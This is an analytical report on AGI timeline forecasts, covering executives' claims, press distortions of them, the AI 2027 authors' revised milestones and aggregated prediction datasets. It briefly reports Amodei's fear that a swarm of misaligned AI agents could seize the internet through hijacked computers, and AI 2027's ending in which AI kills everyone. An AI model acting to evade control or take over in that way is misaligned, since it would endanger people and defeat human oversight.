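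*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd writes that he would have forecast well by assuming that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months. He is one commentator and chose which forecasts to score. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and he reports that his own numbers were too low.

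Superforecasters seem to have noticed their mistake. LEAP asked panelists in 2025 and again in 2026 how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average expectation rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Because these averages compare the same people, the increases are real changes of mind, which ESPAI's waves cannot show. Superforecasters' poor record up to 2025 is therefore an uncertain guide to the dates they give now.

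Company leaders look much worse in the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks prominent public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 forecasts, and only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. Three of the four misses came from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all head AI companies.

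The ledger's results and Todd's conflict less than they appear to. The ledger counts a prediction as a miss once its deadline passes, even if the event happens soon afterwards, whereas Todd treats a short delay as a small error. The ledger also includes only the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. Todd's allowance of up to three times the promised wait is based on claims about the next few months, and there is no evidence yet on whether it holds for claims about AGI several years ahead.

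## Company executives' claims of 2027

Journalists piece together the 2027 date from essays, interviews and product launches in which the heads of a few AI companies talk about the future. The date doesn't come from any survey or forecasting platform. The executives don't share a definition of AGI, and they rarely attach a probability to a year. Most of their statements are more cautious than the headlines.

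### Amodei and "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is behind many of the reports of 2027. He dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI" instead, which Amodei defined in *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024 by a list of properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so it can prove unsolved theorems or write extremely good novels.
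- It can do anything that a person working remotely could do with a computer and an internet connection, and do it better than the most capable people in the world.
- It can work alone on a task for days or weeks and ask for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its developer can run millions of copies at once, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

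Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His definition requires a system to outperform all professionals, a higher bar for skill than the nine in ten required by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. But unlike HLMI, powerful AI does not have to cost less than human workers.

He wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but that it could also take much longer. He then assumed, for the sake of the essay, that it would arrive reasonably soon. The year 2027 appears only in the list of properties, in a hardware forecast that computing clusters would be big enough by then to run millions of copies.

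Amodei made a stronger claim in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated the definition and wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", though it could also be "considerably further out". He saw "a decent chance" that it would come in one to two years and "a very strong chance" that it would come in the next few. He uses the year 2027 in a hypothetical, asking the reader to imagine that 50 million geniuses appear somewhere in the world in about that year and to consider what a national security adviser should worry about.

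He gives two reasons for expecting it soon. First, AI systems have improved smoothly for a decade as companies trained them with more computing power, and he thinks that if this continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. He concedes that the trend's continuation "is not certain". Second, AI now writes much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on the next generation of AI. He thinks AI may be only one or two years from building its successor by itself.

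The trend is in skills that companies know how to measure, so a sceptic can accept it and still doubt the conclusion. A system could score better on every test each year and remain poor at something nobody tests. Amodei treats the remaining gaps as temporary because progress has been fairly even across skills.

Amodei's later essays are harder to turn into a date. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he made the forecast conditional, saying that another year or two of scaling would probably be enough for powerful AI. His case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) does not depend on an arrival year. The essay's phrase "6–12 months" refers to his fear that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could by then be capable of taking over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

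By November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was proposing speed limits set by law and describing steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. According to Parekh's (2026) list of these steps in his newsletter *AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

These steps make the January forecast harder to evaluate, because Amodei is one of the few forecasters who can influence the date. If companies slow down as he asks, powerful AI could arrive later than he expected even if he judged the technology correctly.

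### A system that Altman would call AGI

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the earliest date in interviews for TIME, which Heath (2026) published in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* on 26 August. According to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), a Spanish-language report on the article, Altman said that before the end of 2026 OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI. The headline of a Japanese report, *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026), adds that the system would be internal, so the public might not be able to try it.

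Altman's forecast depends partly on his own idea of what counts as AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But Altman told TIME that the ability to invent new things in a meaningful way comes especially close to what he means by AGI, and that he expected Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, to be the company's first with that ability. A system could meet either standard without meeting the other. For example, it could invent new mathematics but be unable to do most paid work.

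In the same article, Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, estimated that the company had covered about 80% of the distance to AGI. Infobae notes that this is an internal estimate and that there is no accepted scale for measuring that distance. The figure is also easy to mistake for an 80% chance, and it gives no date unless one also knows the speed of progress. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so at a constant pace the remaining 20% would take until 2029. Chen presumably expects the last part to go faster, but the percentage doesn't show by how much.

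OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the launch briefing its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" and said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Both quotations come from *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, an article in the newsletter Tech Trenches that criticises the announcement. It notes that the launch materials did not show how Astra meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI also did not publish Astra's score on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. The article concedes that a high score would not have proved AGI either, because GDPval consists of single tasks, while a job lasts for months.

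Later in the year, at Amazon Web Services' re:Invent conference, Altman predicted that people's expectations of the technology will be completely different by the end of 2027 (Business Standard, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance': OpenAI's Sam Altman*, 2026). He did not predict a specific event, so the remark does not belong in a list of AGI dates.

### Hassabis and the other executives

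Seven weeks after Brockman's remark, the press reported an interview in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said AGI was still two to three years away. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and that he has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it.

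Brockman and Hassabis had seen the same public models, so their disagreement is probably more about the meaning of "AGI" than about the technology. Hassabis also runs a rival company and has little reason to agree that OpenAI reached AGI first.

His earlier forecast was that AGI would "start to emerge" between 2030 and 2035, according to Lockwood, who collects such predictions on his personal website. The new range, late 2028 to late 2029, is earlier, but AGI starting to emerge is a vaguer event than AGI being complete, so it is hard to say by how many years his opinion moved.

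Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, predicted early in 2026 that AI would be able to do most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months, or by sometime in 2027. His prediction excludes manual work, and doing most of the tasks in a profession is much easier than doing all of them, which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, made a different kind of claim in an April 2024 interview, that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive in 2025, and within two years. Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, agrees with Brockman that AGI is already here.

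### Claims without a median

The table sorts these claims by what they say about the forecast curve.

| Speaker and date | Event | Timing | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | Powerful AI | "As early as 2026" | Low point on the curve, height not given |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI | "Decent chance" in 1–2 years, "very strong chance" in the next few | Two points, heights in words only |
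| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human | Probably in 2025 | Above 50% by that year |
| Altman, August 2026 | Internal system that he would call AGI | By the end of 2026 | Flat prediction |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Human-level cognition | Two to three years | Range, probability not given |
| Suleyman, early 2026 | AI able to do most professional tasks | 12 to 18 months | Range, probability not given |
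| Brockman, September 2026 | AGI, in his personal judgement | Already here | Not a forecast |

None of them gives the year by which the speaker sees a 50% chance, which is the figure that surveys and Metaculus report. Musk comes closest. "Probably" means more than 50%, so his median at the time can't have been later than the end of 2025. A flat prediction such as Altman's also implies a median before the deadline, but it doesn't show how confident he is.

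Putting numbers on the words in Amodei's January statement gives a rough estimate of his median. If "a decent chance" means 30% by January 2028 and "a very strong chance" means 85% by January 2031, a straight line between those points crosses 50% in early 2029. With other plausible readings, such as 20% and 80%, or "the next few" meaning three years instead of five, the median falls between early 2028 and mid-2029. These numbers are guesses, but his median comes after 2027 unless "a decent chance" means at least 50%.

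### The right figure to set beside 2027

A journalist who compares "as early as 2027" with the researchers' 2047 is comparing the early end of one forecast with the median of another. The closer match in the 2023 ESPAI survey is the combined forecast's 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. The table shows the early dates from other forecasts beside their medians.

| Forecast | Low point | Median |
|---|---|---|
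| ESPAI, every task, October 2023 | 2027 (10%) | 2047 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system, October 2026 | March 2028 (25%) | November 2030 |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 2030 (25%) | 2033 |
| LEAP experts, if AGI arrives before 2100, spring 2026 | 2039 (25%) | 2050 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | 2027 to 2028 ("decent chance") | Not given |

The executives' date of 2027 is much less of an outlier compared with the forecasts' low-probability dates. It is the same year as ESPAI's 10% date and close to Metaculus's low-probability date. The match is still rough, because "a decent chance" probably means more than 10%, and the predicted events differ.

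Even after the correction, Amodei expects faster progress than LEAP's expert panel does. The panel gives AGI a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century, while Amodei sees a decent chance of something more skilled by about January 2028. He may mean a chance below 25%, and the event the panel forecasts also requires a product on sale and the agreement of most panelists, but these differences are unlikely to explain the eleven-year gap.

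The low points of a forecast can also shift misleadingly as time passes. Suppose a researcher holds ESPAI's curve, with a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and 20% by 2031. If 2027 ends without HLMI, the rescaling described earlier moves her 10% point to the year when her old curve reached 19% (10% + 0.1 × 90%), which is about 2030 or 2031. Her "as early as" date moves three or four years later, though she has learned only that HLMI didn't arrive by the end of 2027.

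### What the press versions change

Several outlets reported Amodei's January essay within a day or so, and each kept a different part of his timing. Fortune (2026) wrote that powerful AI "may materialize as soon as the next one to two years", and Semafor wrote that it "could be two years away". Both are hedged, but neither sentence includes his warning that it could be considerably further out, or his distinction between a decent chance soon and a very strong chance a little later. According to the description of a separate Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he thinks it is "just a few years away", which is closer to his stronger claim.

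Paraphrases can also change the predicted event. Lockwood lists Amodei as expecting "superintelligence" as early as 2026, but in the essay Lockwood cites, Amodei wrote that powerful AI *could* come that early.

Headlines about the other executives went further. Fortune's headline on Suleyman gave 18 months "for all white-collar work to be automated by AI", keeping only the later end of his range and changing most professional tasks to all white-collar work. The headline also appeared in a list of popular stories beside Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026), where readers had no date from which to count the 18 months.

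Infobae's headline attributes the 80% estimate to Altman, but the article attributes it to Chen and explains that it is not a measurement. Someone who reads only the headline will think the chief executive vouches for the figure.

Two headlines used opposite ends of Hassabis's "two to three years". Kanchwala's has AGI arriving "within three years", the late end. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), a French news story, has it arriving as early as 2028, the early end, though the body of the story gives 2028 or possibly 2029. A reader who saw both headlines could think Hassabis had made two forecasts.

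A single article can present the same dates as both the earliest and the central estimate. Mint's *5 bold predictions on AI, gold prices, Anthropic, Nvidia and real estate* summarises an investor letter by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a fund. Near the top, the article says the letter raises the possibility of AGI "as early as 2027-2028". Further down, it says he expects AGI "around 2027-2028". The first phrase describes the early end of a forecast and the second describes its middle, which can be years apart. Mint took the letter from NDTV, and the Wall Street Journal had reported it before that, so the change may have happened at any step.

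### When AGI was a sum of money

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by what a system can do, but its contract with Microsoft reportedly defined it by profit. According to Tech Trenches, which relies on TechCrunch's account of reporting by The Information, the companies agreed in 2023 that AGI meant systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. If this third-hand account is right, it would explain why the term mattered to both companies.

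A forecast of when a company will make $100 billion in profit depends on the market as well as the technology. If several companies built machines able to do most jobs, competition might drive prices so low that none of them made that much. A company could also make that much from systems far less capable than humans, if enough people paid for them.

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave it a reason to declare AGI, because its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would have ended once it was judged to have reached AGI. Microsoft had the opposite interest. On 27 April 2026 the companies changed the terms so that the payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". At the Astra launch, Brockman confirmed that AGI no longer triggers anything in the contract and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

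His claim to have reached AGI came 129 days after the change, and Tech Trenches presents the sequence as evidence that OpenAI began using the term more loosely once it no longer affected the money. The timing alone is weak evidence, since Astra was also OpenAI's strongest model so far. But because of the change, declaring AGI no longer has any financial effect on OpenAI under the contract, so outsiders should read less into such a declaration.

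### Incentives and access

Critics of executives' dates usually point out that the executives, like Anthropic's staff, profit when people expect AI to advance quickly. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic filed draft papers to go public, and xAI raised $20 billion, while their leaders were warning about the pace of AI. Amodei acknowledged the problem in 2024, when he said he had written so little about the benefits of AI partly because he didn't want to look like a propagandist.

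Commentators disagree about how far this explains what Amodei writes. Quartz called his January essay "a positioning statement" as well as a warning. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the idea that Amodei is protecting his market position and sees him as someone close to the frontier who feels obliged to describe what is coming. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, some dismissed it as a "marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" and others thought it didn't go nearly far enough, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

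The incentive does not always favour short timelines. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of the November essay, in which Amodei promised to slow down. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not react badly to the promise.

Executives who were also selling AI, and so had similar incentives, have given much later dates. The head of Baidu, a Chinese AI company, said that AGI was more than ten years away, and Hassabis's earlier range ran to 2035. The impression that executives expect AGI in 2027 therefore partly reflects which executives the press quotes, since an early date makes a better headline.

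The argument for trusting the executives' dates is that they see models and internal data before anyone else. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* published some of that data for the first time in June 2026, including an estimate that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In the January essay, Amodei cites what he can see from inside Anthropic of the next few months' models.

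Privileged access is a good reason to trust an executive's forecast for next spring, but a weaker reason to trust one for 2029. A company knows what its next model can do and perhaps what the one after that will do, which covers at most a year. Beyond that, Amodei is extrapolating a trend that outsiders can mostly see on public benchmarks.

### How the dated claims turned out

If this is right, executives' short-term claims about their own companies should have been more accurate than their claims about AGI, and the few available cases are consistent with that.

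In March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which meant by September 2025 at the latest. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. By that report, the prediction came true at his own company within about ten months. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% of merged code in May 2026 suggests it took somewhat longer. The prediction was late by a few months to a year, or by more if he meant code everywhere. Todd recommends allowing for roughly this much delay in such promises.

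Even where the prediction came true, it covered only part of a software engineer's job. Amodei says in a footnote to the January essay that writing all of the code and doing the whole job are "very different things", because engineers also test, plan and manage systems.

OpenAI says it met one of its dated goals on time. In October 2025 Altman set September 2026 as the target for an "automated research intern". On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached this goal, which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The company's next target, an automated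 AI researcher by March 2028, will be a better test because it is further away.

Claims about general human-level AI have done worse. Musk's 2025 date passed, and his two-year limit ran out in April 2026. In January 2026, Amodei still thought powerful AI was at least a year away, and his definition of it is close to Musk's "smarter than the smartest human".

Amodei's earliest date has slipped too. In October 2024 he said powerful AI could come as early as 2026, which was then at least 15 months away. In January 2026 he said it could be as little as one to two years away, which means 2027 at the earliest. His earliest date moved about a year later in 15 months, so it was hardly any closer.

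A salesman who always says the breakthrough is a year or two away would produce that record. An honest forecaster would too, if he gave 2026 a small chance and then moved the early end of his range later when it didn't happen, as the rescaling requires. A claim that something could come as early as a certain year is compatible with almost any outcome, so it can't count as a failure and would have earned little credit if it had come true.

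Whether Altman meets his deadline of the end of 2026 depends on what he will call AGI. OpenAI's president already thinks the company has reached it, so Altman can meet the deadline by agreeing with him. Hassabis's two to three years end in October 2029, and by then he may face the same choice of definition.

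## Press reports that the authors of AI 2027 moved their AGI date

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, had moved his forecast for advanced AI later. In October a news site reported that he had pushed AGI back to 2034. His median forecast for AGI in January was December 2030, and by October he had moved his dates earlier twice.

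### The year in the title

The reports concern a scenario called *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* describes step by step how an imaginary company, OpenBrain, automates programming and then AI research during 2027. Its AI systems design ever better successors, a process that forecasters call an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives before the end of the year. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI kills everyone.

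When *AI 2027* came out, its authors had different median forecasts. Co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Other authors, including Alexander, had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", which means there is roughly a one-in-five chance that AI advances at least that quickly.

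According to the AI Futures Project's list of past statements, Kokotajlo's median was 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025. A reporter who read the year in the title as his median was therefore only a few months out of date. The same reading was wrong by four years for co-author Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was 2031. Lifland has himself been casual about the distinction between median and mode. In a podcast interview with Filan (2026), *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he described the scenario as an attempt to show what was most likely, "median or the mode or whatever".

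The title also doesn't make clear which event it dates. AI 2027 describes AI taking over coding, research and nearly everything else within a year, so 2027 is the date for all of them. The authors' forecasts put years between these events, so a journalist who updates "the 2027 date" has to choose which event to date.

### The milestones and their medians

The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term AGI and forecasts narrower milestones:

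- **Automated coder.** An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher.** A company would rather rely on AI alone than have a team of the best human researchers without AI. This requires research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and at learning from the results.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI.** The system is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When the group does write "AGI", this is what it means.
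- **Superintelligence.** The system's lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

The first two milestones concern only the work of AI companies. None of the four requires machines to do physical work, and unlike HLMI, none requires them to cost less than people.

The table gives the two men's medians. Most come from the group's own posts, but the superintelligence medians come second-hand from the vendor blog Apolo and are less reliable. The April 2026 AGI dates are the January dates minus a year and a half, the shift the authors reported.

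| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Superintelligence | 2031 | Mid-2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | AGI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
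| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In November the authors also gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. If each end of that range is one author's forecast, one author's median for AGI is in 2027 and another's is later.

The forecasts from August on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which the earlier ones may not. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) acknowledges that the group had been unclear about this. Its documents implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, while some authors were assuming there would be none. Clarifying the assumption may therefore account for a little of the movement between April and August. Since AI companies have begun to delay training runs, a forecast without this assumption would now be later.

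### How 2034 became a date for AGI

The October report was Voss's *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (2026), on the site Auton AI News. It first says that Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. A few lines later, it gives 2034 as the date for superintelligence and the early 2030s for autonomous coding. The headline used the superintelligence date for AGI.

This made the change look more than twice as large as it was. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, but the article reported a move of seven years.

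2034 was apparently not Kokotajlo's date even for superintelligence. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project had released a computer model of AI progress on an interactive website, and newspapers took their figures from there. The group later explained that the site's default settings were Lifland's, and that reporters had presented the resulting forecast as Kokotajlo's view.

It was probably not a median either. By default, the site showed a single run of the model with every setting at its median value. The date from that run can differ a good deal from the median date across many runs with varied settings. Suppose a milestone needs two independent breakthroughs, each with an even chance of arriving by 2030. A run with both at their medians reaches the milestone in 2030, but the chance that both have arrived by then is only 25%, so the true median is later.

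There seems to be a gap of this kind in Lifland's own numbers. His January median for AGI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, which puts the model's median at about mid-2036. That is two years after the date the press gave for superintelligence, even though superintelligence is a harder milestone than AGI.

The article was also out of date. It mentions that the revision happened in January, but opens with "Now he's moved it." By the time it was published, the authors had released two further updates, in April and August, and Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was only 13 months away. The article gave the January forecast accurately but wrongly presented it as news, as the press does when it repeats survey results years later.

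*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) appeared four weeks after the 2034 headline, with the subtitle "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Kokotajlo had moved his date for the superhuman AI researcher from the end of 2028 into 2027, but anyone who believed both the headline and the subtitle would think he had moved his date seven years in a month.

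### What the larger outlets reported

The January coverage was better. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* describes 2027 as the most likely year for automated coding, gives 2034 only for superintelligence, and quotes Kokotajlo as saying "around 2030". The Guardian's report, which the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, leads with the delay to autonomous coding.

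The AI Futures Project still found errors in both papers' reports, and in those of the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. All four compared the old most likely year with the new model's result at median settings. Since the most likely year usually comes before the median, this comparison exaggerates a delay. The Independent's "about a three-year delay" was nevertheless close, since Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half.

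The group also accuses the Guardian of implying that the authors had been confident of 2027. That seems a little harsh, since a Romanian summary of the Guardian's article, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, repeats the article's caveat that 2027 was only the "most likely" date and that other team members had later ones. The false certainty is mostly in the Guardian's headline, which refers to a timeline for the destruction of humanity.

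The group caused some of the confusion. It admits it did not publish its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. Its December announcement also gave a shift of "about 3-5 years", which applied to the model with Lifland's settings. The group has since switched the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings. According to a comment under the AI Futures Project's correction, the authors wrote to each publication's contact address. Only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong.

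Smaller outlets kept less of the detail. The newsletter *The Prophecy Industrial Complex* reported that AI 2027 had "quietly nudged" its median for AGI from 2027 to about 2030, treating the year in the title as the whole team's median. It also dated the launch of AI 2027 to early 2024, when the authors had only begun a first draft.

The group's next scenario could cause the same mistake. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, which would otherwise have come in 2030. The AI Futures Project calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". A headline saying that the group now expects superintelligence in 2040 would present a recommendation as a forecast and also get the date wrong.

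### Why the authors moved

Voss attributes the January delay to slow progress in the real world, including limits on energy and data centres. Kokotajlo did write that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. But the AI Futures Project attributes most of the change to repairs to its model. With Lifland's settings, the date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, moved five years later:

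| Reason | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New estimates of various settings | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

Most of the five-year delay reflects problems with the old model rather than new evidence about AI. The largest part includes corrections for a bug and a conceptual error, which was that the old model ignored how software improvements get harder to find. Only about 0.6 years comes from AI having improved more slowly than expected on METR's measure of task length.

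The moves in the other direction had more to do with events. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimated time for the task length to double from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a judgement that no measurement could have determined.

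*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. His published median was six months earlier, partly because the full model lets the doublings speed up as automation spreads.

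Forecasts based on uplift, revenue and task length gave him nearly the same date, which he took as a reason for more confidence. But the authors concede that they may have unconsciously chosen settings that confirmed their existing views.

The November change rests mainly on one report. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of reaching that speedup by November had been less than 4%. Simple extrapolations then put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs that match the new estimate, put it in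 February 2027.

METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's overall pace, and the estimate covers only Anthropic. The authors wrote the post quickly and warn that it may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the conclusion.

### Are forecasts that keep moving worthless?

Sceptics can point to Kokotajlo's poor record. His median for AGI was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and nearly five years away three years later, in January 2026. *The Prophecy Industrial Complex* refers to this pattern in its heading "The Horizon Keeps Receding".

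The authors replied in the subtitle of the April update: "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Their forecasts have moved earlier three times in a row since January. Their medians had also moved earlier in the years before they moved later. Kokotajlo's fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in 2022, and Lifland's from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something, and it would be harder to trust one who never did.

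Until November, Lifland's changes were also small compared with his stated uncertainty. In December 2025, his range for an automated coder ran from mid-2027 (10th percentile) to 2085 (90th percentile), so wide that few outcomes could contradict it. By August his median had moved about two and a half years earlier, well inside that range. But in November he put the superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone, in 2027, so his median for an automated coder must have moved by about five years, to the early edge of the range or beyond it.

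Kokotajlo's August range was much narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030, so it was easier to prove wrong. He wrote in December that he expected his next revision to bring his dates forward. It did, but since he already expected this, he could have made part of the change immediately.

The authors also defend their detailed scenario on the grounds that people can check it. In April they judged that events were moving at roughly 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*, and in August at 70–90%. This is more than most forecasters offer, although the authors chose the measures and did the grading themselves. They also acknowledge that China has not merged its AI projects into a national effort, which the scenario had it doing by mid-2026, and that the public pays AI less attention than they predicted.

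The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, makes nearly the opposite complaint. He thinks forecasters who moved their dates in November should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going. He still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, while the authors consider it likely.

The November forecast should be easier to test than the earlier ones because its deadline is the end of 2027. But it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the forecasters are campaigning for one, so nobody will be able to score the forecast if they succeed.

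## Articles and charts that compare or average the dates

Many readers see the dates from surveys, forecasting platforms and executives together in a list, on a chart or in an average. The largest collection comes from AIMultiple, a firm that evaluates new technologies. Its principal analyst, Cem Dilmegani, keeps adding to the collection, which grew from about 8,600 predictions in early 2025 to about 9,800 in February 2026 and 10,000 in November 2026.

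### What 10,000 predictions contain

In *AGI/Singularity*, Dilmegani counts more than 6,000 respondents to 11 surveys, 3,900 forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi, and 18 individual researchers and executives. The downloadable summary data file has 274 data points.

The total almost certainly counts some people more than once. Dilmegani lists 1,800 forecasters for Metaculus's question on weakly general AI, 1,900 for its question on general AI and 180 for a third on a long Turing test. Those add up to 3,880, nearly the whole platform total, and many users presumably answered more than one question.

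He defines AGI as a system that "matches human cognitive abilities across all tasks". The surveys in his collection asked about other events:

| Survey | Event | 50% date, as Dilmegani gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | AGI, according to 21 people at a conference on the subject | About 2050 |
| 2012–13 | AI can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 (ESPAI) | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2060 |
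| 2018 | 99% of paid tasks, as well as an average person | 2068 |
| 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median worker | 2060 |
| 2022 (ESPAI) | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2059 |
| 2023 (ESPAI) | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| 2026 (LEAP experts) | Non-physical work, better than 90th-percentile professionals, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |

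Dilmegani writes that survey respondents increasingly expect the singularity earlier. In the table, the dates get later until 2018, earlier until 2023 and then later again. Only the three ESPAI waves share a question, so changes in wording could explain most of these shifts. He also uses "singularity" to mean AGI, although it usually means the runaway progress that some people expect to follow AGI.

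The individual predictions were made at very different times. Dilmegani lists Jensen Huang's remark of March 2024 that AI would match people on any test within five years, though Huang has since said that AGI is already here. He also lists 2040 for Patrick Winston, who died in 2019.

For his chart, Dilmegani averages each year's predictions separately for individuals, surveys and platforms, using weights he does not explain. In his platform figures for August 2026, three Metaculus questions had dates of 2028, 2029 and 2033, and a Manifold market on a Turing test had 2034. If the weights are the numbers of forecasters, the average is about 2031, a date that none of the four groups gave for its own event. Kalshi traders put a 45% chance on OpenAI announcing AGI by 2030, but that probability doesn't give a median date, so it can't be included in the average unless someone makes one up.

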